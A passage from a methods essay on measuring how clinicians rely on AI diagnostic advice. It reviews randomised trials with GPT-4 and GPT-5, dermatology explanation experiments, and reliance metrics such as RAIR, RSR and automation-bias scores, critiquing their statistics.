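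Applying a rubric takes judgement, so graders should not know which answers had AI help. Goh and colleagues hid this from their graders and mixed in answers from the AI working alone. Two doctors graded each case and discussed it if their scores differed by more than 10%. Their agreement was respectable (weighted kappa 0.66) but leaves room for error. Blinding can also fail if graders recognise a chatbot's prose, and a rubric that rewards completeness may favour a language model, which will fill in every part of the answer, over a doctor who is short of time.

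Most studies use their own rubric, as *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so readers usually cannot compare scores across studies. Researchers can instead ask blinded specialists which of two assessments they prefer. In a cardiology trial described in the same paper, specialists preferred the AI-assisted assessment 46.7% of the time and the one the cardiologist wrote without AI 32.7% of the time.

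### Three results and complementarity

Whatever score it uses, a study needs results for the clinician alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. The clinician's unaided score is needed to tell whether the AI helped, and the AI's own score is needed to tell whether clinicians improved on its advice or made it worse. A comparison of the AI with unaided clinicians is not evidence about what happens when clinicians use it.

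Complementarity means that the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone. In the earlier example of 100 cases, clinicians alone were right in 70 and the AI in 80. Only the AI was right in 20 cases, and only the clinicians were right in 10. If nothing changes in the remaining cases, the combined score is 70, plus the number of those 20 cases in which clinicians accept the AI's right advice, minus the number of those 10 in which they accept its wrong advice.

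| Right advice accepted (of 20) | Wrong advice accepted (of 10) | Combined score | Compared with each alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 76 | Better than clinicians, worse than AI |
| 20 | 10 | 80 | Same as AI |
| 16 | 2 | 84 | Better than both |

Compared with the AI alone, clinicians get one fewer case right whenever they reject right advice and one more whenever they reject wrong advice. To achieve complementarity, they must therefore reject more wrong recommendations than right ones. This gets harder as the AI improves. If the AI were right 95 times, there might be 27 cases in which only the AI was right and 2 in which only the clinicians were. To beat the AI, they would have to reject one of the 2 wrong recommendations and none of the 27 right ones, or both wrong ones and at most one right one.

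According to epocrates, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the model. When the model was better, the combination did worse than the model alone, though the people may still have done better than they would have without help. If a hospital requires a doctor to make every diagnosis, the improvement over an unaided doctor is what matters in practice, even if the model alone would do better still.

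The score for AI alone is hard to interpret. Goh and colleagues refined their prompt over several attempts before running GPT-4 alone, while the doctors in their trial had no training in prompting. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI suggested seven next steps although the rubric allowed three, so the researchers graded the first three. Their paper gives the AI's score as 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion.

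The AI also has to answer before it sees a clinician's opinion, because that opinion can influence its answer, as probably happened in Everett and colleagues' trial. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of language models 61 published cases, with and without a simulated clinician's reasoning. Reasoning that included the correct diagnosis raised the share of answers containing it by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Reasoning that left it out lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

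### Trials of language models

In late 2023, Goh and colleagues ran the trial that drew attention to these comparisons. They gave 50 American doctors, about half of them still in training, an hour to work through up to six written cases. They randomly assigned 25 to use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference UpToDate, and the other 25 to use only the usual resources.

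Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the estimated benefit of GPT-4 was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and its estimated advantage over doctors working without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

All 22 doctors whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in writing prompts might have helped. Interviews in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) point to another possible reason. The 12 clinicians in that study mostly used language models to look things up, and would scan an answer for one confirming detail before moving on.

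This trial is weaker evidence against GPT-4 than its headline suggests. Goh and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The odds of a final diagnosis that was at least partly correct were 1.9 times as high with GPT-4, with an interval from 0.9 to 4.0, which is consistent with a substantial improvement. GPT-4's score when used alone came from only three attempts at each of the six cases.

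A separate trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), tested 92 doctors on decisions about managing patients. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points (2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026). The same review says differences in the tasks, the scoring or the way doctors used the chatbot could explain why this trial found a benefit and the diagnostic one did not. GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it, as Rahdari and colleagues note, so this trial did not show complementarity either.

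Everett and colleagues kept the cases and rubric of the diagnostic trial but changed how doctors worked with GPT-4. They instructed it to analyse each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and comment on each diagnosis. The doctor could then discuss the case with it. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than unaided doctors (4.7 to 15), and those who answered first improved by 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6). Among doctors who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12.

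Everett and colleagues attribute the better results to the new workflow, because unaided doctors scored almost the same in both trials (74% and 75%). But none of their doctors used an ordinary chatbot, so the comparison is between volunteers recruited a year apart. Doctors had become more familiar with the technology by then. Everett and colleagues report that 32% of participants in the earlier trial were first-time users, against 8% in the later one. The later trial also required doctors to submit every case to the AI, while the earlier one let them use it as little as they liked. The workflow may well have helped, but researchers would have to randomise doctors between the ordinary and customised versions to show this.

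Randomised trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning now include the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues, Everett and colleagues' trial, and one with GPT-5, a model from 2025. Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, still describes Goh and colleagues' trial as the only one. For the GPT-5 trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 doctors, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose up to ten complex kidney cases. Doctors in the AI group answered, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated in advance, and could then revise their answer. Top-3 accuracy was 57.5% in the AI group, 37.2% in the group without AI, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

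The measured benefit depends on which baseline is used. Doctors in the AI group scored 25.4% before they saw the advice. With it, they improved on their own first answers by 32 percentage points but finished 20 points ahead of the group without AI. Random assignment should have made the two groups about equally good without help. The 12-point gap between their unaided scores may be chance, or doctors may put less effort into a first answer when they know that help is coming. The comparison between groups is safer because low effort on first answers would not inflate the measured benefit.

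Doctors in this trial missed much of the possible benefit of GPT-5's advice. They corrected 85 of the 178 responses in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. Bentegeac and colleagues also report that only 1 of 69 correct first answers became wrong after wrong advice. However, the published percentages imply about 270 responses in the AI group, and the 25.4% that were correct at first come to about 69. The 69 therefore seem to be all the correct first answers, including those where GPT-5's advice was also correct, so the figure does not show how often doctors resisted GPT-5's mistakes.

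| Trial | Score | Clinicians without AI | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (GPT-4) | Rubric | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues (customised GPT-4) | Rubric | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues (GPT-5) | Top-3 diagnosis | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

None of the three trials demonstrated complementarity. The unaided doctors in the GPT-5 trial had no other resources to consult, so the larger benefit in that trial does not show that newer models are easier to work with. Bentegeac and colleagues also mention a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors first took a course on AI. The doctors scored 71.4% with AI and 42.6% without it. Training may have contributed to this unusually large gain, but the setting and the doctors also differed from those in the other trials.

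### Explanations for doctors and for the public

Explanations might help clinicians recognise good advice. Xu, Hu and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a different title). In one, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care doctors named skin diseases from photographs, giving up to three diagnoses for each. Every participant saw 12 images. Some received only the AI's prediction and its confidence, while others also received a heat map, a set of similar images or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model from 2023.

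AI advice raised the public's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Almost all of this gain came from harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. Since half of the images showed melanoma, accuracy on melanoma must have risen by only about 1 point. The written explanations had the largest effects, both helpful and harmful.

| What the public saw | Change when AI was right | Change when AI was wrong | Overall change |
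|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The overall gains depend on how often the AI was wrong, which Xu and colleagues fixed at 2 images out of 12. With written explanations, a gain of 13.4 points on the 10 images the AI got right and a loss of 21.1 points on the 2 it got wrong give an overall gain of about 7.7 points ((10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12). If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, this gain would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to about 61%.

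The doctors' top-1 accuracy rose from 11.5% to 33.0% with AI, and wrong advice barely affected it. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors were resilient to the AI's errors. Zewe's MIT News article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, similarly reports that incorrect advice did not mislead clinicians. But the doctors were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so the drop would have looked small even if wrong advice had turned all their correct answers into incorrect ones.

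The doctors passed over much of the AI's correct advice. The AI was right on about 79% of the images, so they could have more than doubled their assisted top-1 score by copying it. Their top-3 accuracy rose much further than their top-1 accuracy, from 16.1% to 59.6%, which suggests that many added the AI's diagnosis to their list but did not put it first. This counts as under-reliance under the study's scoring, though it may be sensible caution when a photograph is the only information available.

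Zewe also reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. Their top-1 accuracy rose by 25.8 points with it and by 17.7 points with written explanations, but the difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4 points). The two experiments also can't show by themselves that expertise protects people from bad explanations, because the doctors and the public had different tasks. A group of 320 medical students provides better evidence because they did the same task as the doctors. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong.

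### Analysing repeated answers

The 244 completed cases in the first GPT-4 trial are not independent. Answers from the same doctor tend to be similar because some doctors are better than others, and answers to the same case tend to be similar because some cases are harder. An ordinary t-test assumes independence, so it can make a result look much more certain than it is.

When each doctor belongs to only one group, researchers can use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between doctors, to estimate the loss of information. They divide the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of answers per doctor and *r* is the intraclass correlation. Goh and colleagues planned for a correlation between 0.05 and 0.15. With about five answers per doctor, their 244 answers would carry about as much information as 150 to 200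 independent ones. The loss is far greater in image studies. If 20 clinicians each read 100 images and the correlation is 0.1, their 2,000 answers carry only about as much information as 183 independent ones.

A mixed model deals with both kinds of resemblance. It gives every clinician and every case its own adjustment:

score = average + effect of AI + clinician's adjustment + case's adjustment + remaining error

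The two adjustments are random effects, so the model treats these clinicians and cases as samples from larger populations. For answers scored only as right or wrong, researchers use a logistic version of the model, in which the same terms add up to the log odds of a right answer.

Goh and colleagues used random effects for both doctors and cases. Everett and colleagues used a random effect for doctors but treated the six cases as fixed, which adjusts for the difficulty of those six but gives no basis for generalising to others. A random effect for cases is better for generalising, although it would not make six cases representative of medicine. Everett and colleagues' model also had no term for the session, although they had randomised doctors by session.

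The basic model assumes that AI helps every clinician equally. Researchers with enough answers per person can add random slopes that let the effect of AI vary between clinicians and between cases. The 20 dermatologists who did worse with explanations are a reason to consider this, although some would probably have done worse by chance even if explanations helped everyone equally.

Logistic models produce odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Bentegeac and colleagues found an odds ratio of 2.8, but doctors with AI were right only about 1.5 times as often as doctors without it (57.5% against 37.2%). Papers should give the percentages too.

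The analysis should also account for repeated answers from the AI. Goh and colleagues counted GPT-4's three runs as repeated attempts by one participant, which partly explains the wide interval around the model's 16-point lead. Bentegeac and colleagues compared GPT-5 with doctors using a simple test that ignored repeated answers. They call the resulting *p*-values descriptive, and readers should treat them as no more than that.

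### Grouping cases by difficulty

Researchers often ask whether AI helps more with hard cases. They can find a large gain even if the AI does nothing when they define hard cases as those the study's unaided clinicians mostly got wrong, then compare those clinicians' accuracy on them with that of clinicians who had AI.

Suppose 60% of clinicians would get a case right, and three clinicians answer it without AI. The chance that none is right is 0.4³ = 6.4%, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 28.8%. So the case will look hard, with at most one of the three right, about 35% of the time. Now suppose a study has 1,000 cases of this same difficulty, and other clinicians answer them with a useless AI.

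| Unaided clinicians who were right (of 3) | Expected cases | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with useless AI | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 352 | 27% | 60% | +33 points |
| 2 | 432 | 67% | 60% | −7 points |
| 3 | 216 | 100% | 60% | −40 points |
| All cases | 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The AI seems to help clinicians on hard cases and harm them on easy ones because of regression to the mean. The "hard" cases are those on which the unaided clinicians were unlucky, and new clinicians don't share that bad luck. Real cases do differ in difficulty, so a real study would mix a true pattern with this false one. Cusacovich and colleagues, for example, report gains by quartile of difficulty, and readers need to know how the quartiles were defined before relying on those gains.

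Collecting more unaided answers per case reduces the problem. With ten clinicians, the chance that no more than three get the same case right is about 5%. It is better to measure difficulty with a separate set of answers, such as those from a pilot study. Researchers without a pilot can divide the unaided clinicians at random, using one half to sort the cases and the other half as the comparison group.

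Sorting people by their answers can mislead in the same way. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. Deferential members of the public had been less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8% against 72.5%), and Zewe reports this as a finding that the most deferential users were the worst performers. But each person saw only two images with wrong advice. Someone who ignored the AI and was right half the time would have a 25% chance of missing both, compared with 4% for someone who was right 80% of the time. Less accurate people would therefore be labelled deferential more often even if the AI did not influence them. To measure deference, researchers have to check whether people changed their answers after seeing the advice.

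## Compute reliance from first and final answers

In a second-opinion study, researchers can compute most measures of reliance by scoring the first answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong and counting the combinations. Küper and colleagues published these counts for all 5,352 decisions in the German dermatology experiment, so readers can try every measure on the same data and see where the results differ.

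### The eight reliance patterns

A reliance pattern is three digits that show whether the dermatologist's first answer, the AI's advice and the dermatologist's final answer were each correct (1) or wrong (0). For example, 011 means that the dermatologist was wrong at first, received correct advice and gave a correct final answer.

| Pattern | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Share |
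|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 | 10.1% |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 | 0.1% |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 | 23.3% |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | 139 | 2.6% |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1.5% |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | 487 | 9.1% |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | 0.1% |
| 111 | Right | Right | Right | 2,847 | 53.2% |

Adding rows gives the three accuracies. The first answer was right in the four patterns that begin with 1, which contain 3,422 decisions (63.9%). The final answer was right in the four that end with 1, which contain 3,476 decisions (64.9%). The AI was right in the four with 1 in the middle, which contain 4,237 decisions (79.2%).

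The table also shows where the gain of 1 percentage point in accuracy came from. Only 230 of the 5,352 answers changed between right and wrong. Of these, 142 went from wrong to right (139 + 3) and 88 from right to wrong (82 + 6), a net gain of 54 right answers. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 70.5% when the advice was right and fell from 51.0% to 43.9% when it was wrong. The fall was more than twice the rise, but overall accuracy still improved because the AI was right almost four times as often as it was wrong.

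Küper and colleagues report a Cohen's *d* of 4.5 for this gain, which cannot be correct. For before-and-after scores, *d* is commonly the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The dermatologists improved by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, so *d* is about 0.22. Dividing the reported *t* statistic of 3.3 by the square root of 223 also gives 0.22. By the usual conventions that is a small effect, while a *d* of 4.5 would mean that practically every dermatologist improved. They seem to have printed the standard deviation in place of *d*. The same mistake probably explains the *d* of 8.7 they report for a comparison between early-career and established dermatologists, whose accuracy rose by 0.7 and 1.1 points.

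### Why agreement misleads

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of final answers that match the AI's, but it can overstate reliance because it counts answers that matched before the clinician saw the advice. The dermatologists and the AI ended up both right or both wrong in 3,611 decisions (67.5%). In 3,390 of those (94%), they had already matched before the dermatologist saw the advice. Agreement before the advice was 63.5%, so the AI raised it by only 4 points.

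Splitting agreement by whether the advice was right does not solve the problem. Raees and Papangelis call this the traditional view of appropriate reliance, and found it in 10 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Under this view, any wrong final answer is over-reliance if the advice was wrong and under-reliance if the advice was right. Another 10 experiments took what they call the appropriateness view, which considers only cases where the first answer and the advice differed. The two views give almost opposite descriptions of the dermatologists.

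| | Traditional view | Appropriateness view |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 000 and 100: 625 of 1,115 wrong recommendations (56%) | 100: 82 of 569 cases (14%) |
| Under-reliance | 010 and 110: 1,251 of 4,237 right recommendations (30%) | 010: 1,245 of 1,384 cases (90%) |

Most of what the traditional figures count as over-reliance consists of the 543 decisions in which the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing any advice. The appropriateness view shows that the dermatologists ignored nine out of ten chances to correct a mistake, which suggests training them to be less suspicious of the AI. A hospital that read only the traditional figures might train them to be more suspicious.

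The distinction also affects who is responsible for an error. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that AI advice that leads someone to abandon a right answer is ethically different from advice that matches the answer of a person who could not have solved the case alone. The traditional view gives both cases the same label. It also equates "appropriate reliance" with final accuracy, since every right final answer counts as appropriate.

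The third view, which two of the experiments used, sorts all eight patterns by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Under this view, 011 counts as "beneficial over-reliance" even though the clinician has done exactly what the designers hoped, so readers who find "over-reliance" in a paper should check which patterns the term covers.

Agreement is still worth reporting when participants see the advice immediately and there are no first answers to compare. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what it can show in that design. They split final accuracy into two parts:

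final accuracy = right advice accepted + wrong advice overridden

Both parts are shares of all cases, and the formula assumes two possible answers, so overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. In their example, an AI is right on seven of ten cases. Someone who accepts only the seven correct recommendations scores 100%, while someone who accepts four correct ones and all three wrong ones scores 40%. Both have an acceptance rate of 70%. An intervention that raises accuracy may therefore have taught people to recognise errors, or may just have made them accept more advice from an AI that was usually right.

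### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that use only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differed, excluding the other four patterns. A case in which the first answer, the advice and the final answer all match cannot show reliance. If the first answer matches the advice but the final answer differs, the clinician has relied on neither, so it is doubtful that the case measures reliance.

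*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) writes the measures out as sums over cases. In terms of the patterns, they are:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = 011 / (011 + 010) = 139 / 1,384 = 10.0%
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = 101 / (101 + 100) = 487 / 569 = 85.6%

A clinician who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would have a RAIR and an RSR of 100%. One who copied every recommendation would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who never changed an answer would have the reverse. The dermatologists almost never changed their answers, so their high RSR is weak evidence that they could spot bad advice.

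Researchers should therefore report both RAIR and RSR. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone (99% confidence interval: 0.3% to 32.9% higher), but a lower RSR than no explanation (95% confidence interval: 1.0% to 24.6% lower). Reporting only RAIR could have made the examples look like a success.

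A more common measure, the switch fraction, combines the two kinds of disagreement. The dermatologists switched in 221 of 1,953 disagreements, a switch fraction of 11.3%. This measures how often they switched, but not whether they did so when the advice was right. Someone who switched at random in 11.3% of disagreements would have an expected RAIR of 11.3% and an expected RSR of 88.7%, totalling 100%. Anyone who can tell good advice from bad should have a higher total. The dermatologists' total was 95.6%, because they switched more often when the advice was wrong (14.4%) than when it was right (10.0%).

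The scoring may have produced some of that result, which would be alarming if it were reliable. Küper and colleagues counted slider positions from 41 to 60 as wrong for every lesion. Suppose a dermatologist starts at 35, sees advice of 83 and moves to 45. If the lesion is benign, the answer has gone from right to wrong, and the move counts as giving in to bad advice. If the lesion is malignant, 45 is still wrong, and the same move counts as ignoring good advice. The rule can also exaggerate how much dermatologists follow good advice, because one who starts at 55 on a malignant lesion needs to move only 6 points for the change to count as a correction. Determining which effect was larger would require the slider positions.

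The 1,953 disagreements are also not independent, since they come from 223 people looking at the same 24 lesions. Küper and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using weight of advice, which measures how far the slider moved and was higher for right advice. The safest reading is that the dermatologists showed little ability to tell good advice from bad. There is not enough evidence that they favored bad advice.

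### What the dermatologists could have achieved

Accuracy after initial disagreement is another useful measure, reported by 5 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. The dermatologists gave a correct final answer in 626 (139 + 487) of their 1,953 disagreements, or 32%. Choosing between their first answer and the AI's by coin toss would have given about 50%, and always choosing the AI's would have given 71%.

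Whether a person should always choose the AI's answer depends on the kind of errors it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish random errors, which nobody can detect, from systematic ones, which a person might learn to recognise. If all the AI's errors are random, the best policy is to always follow it when it is more accurate than the person and never when it is less accurate. Judging case by case helps only if some of the errors are recognisable. In the dermatology experiment, the researchers chose the five lesions with wrong advice at random, so the errors had no pattern to learn, and a dermatologist could catch them only by reading the image well.

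In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance mixes up two problems. One is following the AI too often or too rarely. The other is failing to tell the cases apart. They separate the two by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task. A much simpler version of this comparison is possible with the eight patterns:

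| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| What the dermatologists did | 64.9% |
| Follow the AI every time | 79.2% |
| Choose correctly in every disagreement | 89.8% |

The last figure comes from the 4,806 decisions in which either the first answer or the advice was right. By this calculation, following the AI too rarely lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by about 14 points, and perfect judgment about when to follow it would have added another 11. The 14-point loss looks easier to fix, but always following the AI would make the dermatologist redundant and would be a bad policy if the AI's accuracy dropped on new patients.

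### Averages for individual clinicians

The RAIR of 10.0% pools everyone's decisions. Researchers can also compute RAIR for each clinician and average the results, which may give a very different number. Suppose one doctor makes a single correctable mistake and corrects it, while another makes nine and corrects one. Pooling gives 2 out of 10, or 20%, but averaging their individual scores of 100% and 11% gives 56%. Pooling gives more weight to clinicians who make more correctable mistakes, while averaging weights all clinicians equally. Either method is defensible, but a paper should state which it used.

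Individual scores need many cases to be reliable. The average dermatologist had 6.2 cases that counted towards RAIR and only 2.6 that counted towards RSR. With two qualifying cases, the RSR can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a clinician with none has no RSR. Ranking clinicians on such scores, or using them to select some for extra training, would mostly reflect chance. A mixed model like the one used for accuracy is a better choice. Researchers can fit it to the disagreements alone, with switching as the outcome and the correctness of the advice as a predictor.

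### Scores for automation bias and self-anchoring

Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026), in *Calibrating Reliance*, use the eight patterns to compare six simulations involving 314 medical professionals. Two are the answer-first parts of the knee MRI and ECG experiments described earlier. The others are a study of spinal X-rays and three studies of endoscopy videos, in which participants assessed bleeding, inflammation and the severity of colitis. Participants gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence.

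They call the switch fraction "deference" and the share of disagreements in which clinicians kept their first answer "determination." Pooled across the six studies, deference was 28% and determination 72%.

Their other measures describe the two kinds of mistake. Automation bias compares right answers lost to wrong advice (100) with right answers kept (101). Self-anchoring bias, a tendency to stick to one's own first judgment, compares mistakes kept despite right advice (010) with mistakes corrected (011). With *N* for the total number of decisions, and each pattern standing for its count, the formulas are:

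automation bias = log [ (100 / (*N* − 100)) ÷ (101 / (*N* − 101)) ]

self-anchoring bias = log [ (010 / (*N* − 010)) ÷ (011 / (*N* − 011)) ]

For the dermatologists, automation bias is the natural logarithm of (82 / 5,270) ÷ (487 / 4,865), which is −1.86. Self-anchoring bias is the natural logarithm of (1,245 / 4,107) ÷ (139 / 5,213), which is 2.43. A score of 0 means the two outcomes were equally common, and a positive score means the mistake was more common than the right choice.

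| Study | Deference | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI (12 clinicians) | 13% | −2.10 | 1.80 | 0.27 |
| Spinal X-ray (7) | 44% | −2.00 | −1.30 | 0.39 |
| ECG (21) | 32% | −1.50 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 30% | −1.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 26% | −1.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 27% | −1.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
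| All six, pooled | 28% | −1.50 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| German dermatologists | 11% | −1.86 | 2.43 | 0.12 to 0.75 |

(The three endoscopy studies had 274 participants between them. The last row comes from applying the formulas to the dermatologists' counts.)

Cabitza and colleagues conclude that automation bias was negligible and that clinicians' main problem was ignoring good advice. The second conclusion has reasonable support. Self-anchoring was positive in five of the six studies, and the dermatologists fit the same pattern, though the estimates from the ECG and bleeding studies were not clearly different from zero.

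"Negligible" is harder to accept. A score of 0 would mean that clinicians gave up half of their right answers when the advice was wrong, so a negative score shows only that they gave up fewer than half. The pooled score of −1.50 corresponds to losing roughly 18% of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to those patients. The logarithmic score makes the loss easy to overlook, while RSR gives the same information directly.

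The formulas also depend on cases unrelated to the bias, because *N* includes every decision. Removing the 3,390 decisions in which the dermatologist and the AI agreed throughout, and the 9 in which they agreed only at first, raises the self-anchoring score from 2.43 to 3.13, even though the dermatologists' responses to disagreement are unchanged. A researcher could therefore lower the score by adding easy cases.

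A related paper, *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), argues that using all the cases gives the automation bias score a larger effective sample than RSR and can make the estimate more precise. The dermatologists' counts show no gain in precision. With the variance formula that Cabitza and colleagues use, the standard error of the automation bias score is 0.121. If we use only the 569 relevant decisions and take the logarithm of 82 / 487, the standard error is 0.119. The other 4,783 decisions add no precision because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the small number of right answers lost.

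The paper by Cabitza and colleagues is also inconsistent about its main results. The table gives pooled scores of −1.50 for automation bias and 0.70 for self-anchoring, while the text gives −1.83 and 0.56. The difference in decisions is modest. By the table's scores, clinicians would have lost about 18% of their threatened right answers and corrected about 33% of their correctable mistakes, compared with about 14% and 36% by the text's scores. The abstract reports that AI raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, but the results section gives 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 5.1). Anyone who cites these figures should say which part of the paper they come from.

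### A single score for appropriate reliance

Cabitza and colleagues also propose a score that combines both kinds of good decision:

appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 000↓ + 111↑) / *N*

The arrows refer to confidence. When the clinician and the AI are both right throughout, the case counts as a success only if the clinician's confidence rose after the advice. When both are wrong throughout, it counts as a success only if confidence fell. Confidence is included because advice can be useful without changing the diagnosis. For example, a doctor who becomes less sure of a wrong diagnosis may order another test.

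The idea is sensible, but it makes the score depend heavily on small changes in confidence. The dermatologists' published counts do not show whose confidence rose or fell. Their score would be 11.8% (629 / 5,352) if confidence never moved in the approved direction and 75.1% (4,019 / 5,352) if it always did. Cabitza and colleagues call a score below 0.2 "insufficient" and one of 0.6 or more "excellent", so the same diagnoses could receive either the lowest grade or the highest.

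The score also has a low ceiling when confidence stays the same. If the dermatologists had chosen correctly every time they disagreed with the AI, with no change in confidence in the other cases, they would have scored 36.5%, which is only "fair". If the AI and the doctors were both right on every case, and the doctors were fully confident from the start, the score would be 0 because their confidence could not rise. The grades are therefore a poor basis for approving or rejecting a system, although Cabitza and colleagues suggest using the score in regulatory assessment.

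Published values of the score also vary between papers. Cabitza and colleagues report 0.17 for the ECG study, while Campagner and colleagues report 0.52 for what appears to be the same study. Different treatment of agreements may explain the gap. Campagner and colleagues report that final answers matched the AI's in 79% of ECG decisions and that clinicians switched to the AI's answer in 10%, so 69% were agreements from the start. Counting half of these as successes would add about 0.35 to the score, which is the difference between the two values. Neither group reports doing this, but one would expect half if confidence were equally likely to rise or fall. For the knee MRI study, the two published values are nearly the same (0.27 and 0.28).

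Researchers who use the score should publish the 000 and 111 counts split by whether confidence rose, fell or stayed the same. Readers can then see how much of the result comes from diagnoses and how much from confidence.

### Measures of influence

Campagner and colleagues argue that even reliance is too narrow a target. They say researchers should measure how much the AI changed people's decisions beyond what chance would produce, and they propose two ways to do so.

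The influence index is the chance-adjusted agreement between the final answers and the AI's, minus the chance-adjusted agreement between the first answers and the AI's. It can be roughly calculated for the dermatologists by assuming that benign and malignant answers were equally common, so two readers would agree half the time by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the 63.5% agreement before the advice becomes 0.27 and the 67.5% after it becomes 0.35, which gives an influence index of about 0.08. The index improves on raw agreement because it subtracts the agreement that existed before the advice. But it does not show whether the influence was good, since a persuasive AI that was always wrong could score highly.

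Appropriate influence is meant to fill that gap. It compares the appropriate reliance score with the score expected by chance:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − observed score) / (1 − score expected by chance)

The chance level is the score expected if the clinician's answers were unrelated to the AI's and confidence were as likely to rise as to fall. In the ECG study, the observed score of 0.52 was slightly above the chance level of about 0.50, so appropriate influence was 0.04. In the knee MRI study, the observed score of 0.28 was below the chance level of about 0.55, so appropriate influence was −0.59.

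Campagner and colleagues interpret the MRI result as a sign that radiologists overlooked correct advice too often. The radiologists did resist correct advice, according to the self-anchoring score, but appropriate influence has the same weakness as the score it is built on. These radiologists were right 79% of the time before seeing the advice, so in many cases the AI confirmed an answer that was already correct. Each of those cases counts against them unless their confidence went up, so a confident expert can get a strongly negative result without rejecting any good advice.

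The overall influence index for the MRI study is also puzzling. The summary table gives it as zero, but the detailed table gives values from 0.03 to 0.18 across all groups of radiologists.

Some other results in the paper need care because of how they were calculated. The paper reports that radiologists need to read only 19 knee scans with AI to avoid one error. However, Cabitza and colleagues found that accuracy in the MRI study rose by just 0.97 percentage points, which means one error avoided for every 103 scans. The figure of 19 comes from a formula that converts a standardised effect into a number of patients. Campagner and colleagues standardised the effect by the spread in error rates between doctors, which is much smaller than the spread between individual decisions, so the AI looks more effective than it was. Dividing the total number of decisions by the net number of errors avoided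 gives the figure directly. For the dermatologists, this is 5,352 / 54, or about 99 decisions per error avoided.

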